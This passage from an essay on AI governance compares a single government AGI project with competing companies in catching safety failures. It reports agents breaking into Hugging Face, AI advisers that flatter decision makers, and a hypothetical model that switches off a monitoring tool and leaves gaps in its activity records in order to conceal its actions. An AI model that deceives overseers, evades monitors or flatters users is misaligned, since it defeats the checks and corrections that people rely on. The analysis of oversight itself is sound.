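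The American government does not yet have a body ready for this work. Its AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement lasted a few months. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence. But if the White House also ran the AGI project, the centre would report to the people whose work it was supposed to check.

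Competing companies get some outside scrutiny that nobody has to arrange. They can test one another's released models, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents because it was the victim. Companies cannot see each other's unreleased models, and they can limit what outside evaluators see. But as Hadshar and Davidson note, merging the companies would remove most of the people in the country with both the skill and a motive to expose a mistake. This is the best reason to think one project would do worse than several.

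### Is the evidence ambiguous, and are mistakes permanent?

Kokotajlo compares AGI with SpaceX's largest rocket, which blew up in test after test even though its engineers had run detailed simulations based on well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training, or a reliable way to measure them afterwards. Evaluators can be misled even by simple tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an AI agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake in the process, which evaluators will miss unless they examine every step.

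However, most decisions about AI models so far have been reversible. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using models or training environments that worried them. A developer can also give a model to a few employees before giving it to everyone. Being able to reverse a decision works well as a safeguard as long as someone notices the problem. It works less well against the failure Kokotajlo fears most, in which a system hides its faults while people give it more access.

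Ambiguous evidence is also a problem for outside reviewers. They may disagree with the project and with one another, and more review cannot settle the question if the data are insufficient. The decision may then depend on who has the burden of proof. Such ambiguity is a reason for caution in any organization that builds AGI, but it does not by itself favour several companies over one project.

### Which historical mechanisms would carry over

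The Manhattan Project is an imperfect guide because, as Mint points out, the government started it, oversaw it and understood the science. Private companies built modern AI, so a government that took over their work would depend on their staff to explain what the systems could do. The ratings in the table are rough judgments about a sole project whose founders had done little to open it to outsiders.

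| Mechanism | Would it carry over? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leader who pushes a preferred answer | Largely | It depends on how the leader runs meetings, and companies have the same problem |
| Silence from fear | Largely | Staff could lose a clearance, face prosecution for disclosing secrets and have no rival employer |
| Mission pressure | Partly | The domestic race would end, but a race with China might be the project's reason for existing |
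| Normalization of deviance | Largely | Models often behave oddly without doing harm, which could make the next oddity seem acceptable |
| A reversed burden of proof | Depends on the rules | A binding requirement for a safety case would prevent it on paper |
| Compartmentalization | Partly | Spies are a real threat, but the project could let safety staff cross compartments |
| Overconfidence from access to secrets | Uncertain | The evidence is mixed even for intelligence agencies |
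| Suppression of moral and strategic dissent | Largely | Leaders could hold back objections to the project's purpose without slowing it down |
| Suppression of technical warnings | Partly | Leaders would be in danger too, but only if they believed the warning |
| Calculations without outside review | Largely | Few experts would have access, and many would share assumptions |

Technical and strategic dissent would also be harder to tell apart than in 1945. Scientists at Los Alamos could calculate how much uranium was safe to store in one place. An engineer who thinks a model is concealing its goals may have only a few odd test results, and a director who wants to proceed could dismiss her warning as a philosophical disagreement.

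### When AI systems advise the people who decide

Oppenheimer's physicists did their own calculations, but in an AGI project, AI systems might do much of the research, test other systems and advise the director on whether to proceed.

Fewer people would then be able to object. Suppose each researcher who works with a model has a 2% chance of noticing a hidden fault and reporting it, independently of the others. With 300 researchers, at least one will almost certainly report it. With 30, the chance is 45%. AI systems could report faults too, but a thousand copies of one model may share a blind spot and be little more useful than a single reviewer. Copies of the model under suspicion may be even less useful.

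AI advisers also tend towards *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, detailed in their 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real personal conflict with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a more critical one. They also trusted their model more and rated its answers higher.

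An adviser can mislead without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers from examples. Sycophantic AI made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers". If an AI offers 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12, both examples are correct, but they fit the guess as well as the rule, so they can't reveal the mistake. Similarly, a director who believed a model was safe could collect a hundred true reports of good behaviour that would not reveal whether the belief was mistaken.

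The broadest experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. They recorded which way each person leaned, then let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it, yet on average people moved away from that leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, they also became slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leaning.

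Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the benefit to the chatbot also raising useful points people had overlooked. When they told it to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank until choices were about as polarized as without AI. So sycophancy harmed people's decisions, but the information usually outweighed that harm. An experienced director may gain less than these participants because she already knows most of the arguments.

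*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while the others became more cautious and more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more confident, which is more worrying than their loss of accuracy, because one company's share price is a weak test. The optimists would have looked right if it had risen further.

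Asking several AI advisers may not help if they all agree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied too heavily on a panel of AI advisers when its members largely agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. A project could ensure that at least one adviser uses a different model and has not heard what the director wants.

AI might also help teams share information that compartmentalization keeps separate. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, members revealed more of what only they knew about the best candidate when a model prompted the whole group. A system with access to several compartments could prompt each team for facts that another needed, though it would also be a tempting target for spies. None of these experiments involved experts making a safety decision, so they are only a rough guide to how a director would use such advice.

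### A disputed test

Suppose an AGI project must decide whether to start using a new model internally. In one test, the model switched off a monitoring tool that it had no reason to touch. The testing team can't tell whether the model was trying to hide something or the test was badly designed. Before the test, they thought there was a 5% chance that the model would conceal its actions. They think a model that conceals its actions is six times as likely as a harmless one to switch off the tool, so they should raise their estimate to 24%.

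Meanwhile, the team that runs the computers has found gaps in the model's activity records. Such gaps are five times as likely if the model conceals its actions, so this team should raise its estimate from the same 5% to 21%. Anyone who knew both facts should reach 61%, assuming that a harmless fault would not tend to cause both.

In a closed project, two teams work in separate compartments, and each treats its own finding as a probable glitch. A well-checked project has a safety team that reads both sets of records before every deployment, so it would notice that the two findings together make concealment more likely than not.

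One tester in the closed project is more worried about a result than her colleagues are, but she calls it a "possible test fault". She has heard that someone lost a clearance after objecting to an earlier model, and she can't find out whether that is true. In the well-checked project, she could pause the deployment or use a dissent channel, and she would get a written answer within days. Even there, she might say nothing if her manager had made clear what answer he wanted.

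**Reaching those who decide.** The closed project's director gets a one-line summary that mentions an anomaly under investigation. She tells her AI adviser how important the deployment is before asking for its opinion, and most of the points it raises favour going ahead. In the well-checked project, the board receives the tester's own words, as Truman received those of his scientific advisers in 1949.

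**Weighing.** The closed project's director has a secret report that China is three months behind. She asks the testers to prove that the model is hiding something. They can show only a 24% chance that it is, so she approves the deployment. In the well-checked project, the people who want to deploy the model must show that it is safe, and they can't do that either. The board orders a new test and allows the model only limited work, without network access, until the results arrive.

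The well-checked project could still misjudge the model's safety. Its reviewers might share the testers' suspicion that the test was faulty, or the new test might miss the problem. There is also a 39% chance that the model is harmless, in which case the project will have lost time for nothing. If a less careful rival caught up in the meantime, the delay could be dangerous.

### Compared with competing companies

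If one of five secretive companies had trained the model instead, the worried tester could resign and join a competitor. If she worked in California and her job was to assess serious risks, state law would protect her for reporting the danger to the authorities. An outside evaluator might also be in the building. Her warning would therefore have a better chance of being heeded than in the closed project, though the company might be only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor and under even more pressure to deploy.

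The companies are also closed off from one another, like compartments in a secret program. If two of them had trained similar models, one might see a model switch off a monitoring tool and another might find gaps in a model's records. With five companies, as with five equal compartments, there is only a 20% chance that the same company will have both facts. A sole project could easily combine them, if its own rules allowed it. Competing companies would have to share incident reports, and they may be reluctant to because the reports could reveal their methods or embarrass them.

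Compared with a typical AI company today, a closed sole project would probably handle this case worse and a well-checked one better. The choice therefore depends heavily on which kind a government would build and whether it would stay that way. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that checks written into a single project would last, because its leaders could drop them once the project became very powerful. A competitor is harder to get rid of, but companies can drop their promises too, and several of the checks on them are voluntary.

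A government could also get some of the benefits of a single project without merging the companies, by requiring them all to pause at the same threshold and report dangerous behaviour to a common body. Inspectors would have to check five companies for violations instead of one, but they would not be inspecting their own government's project.
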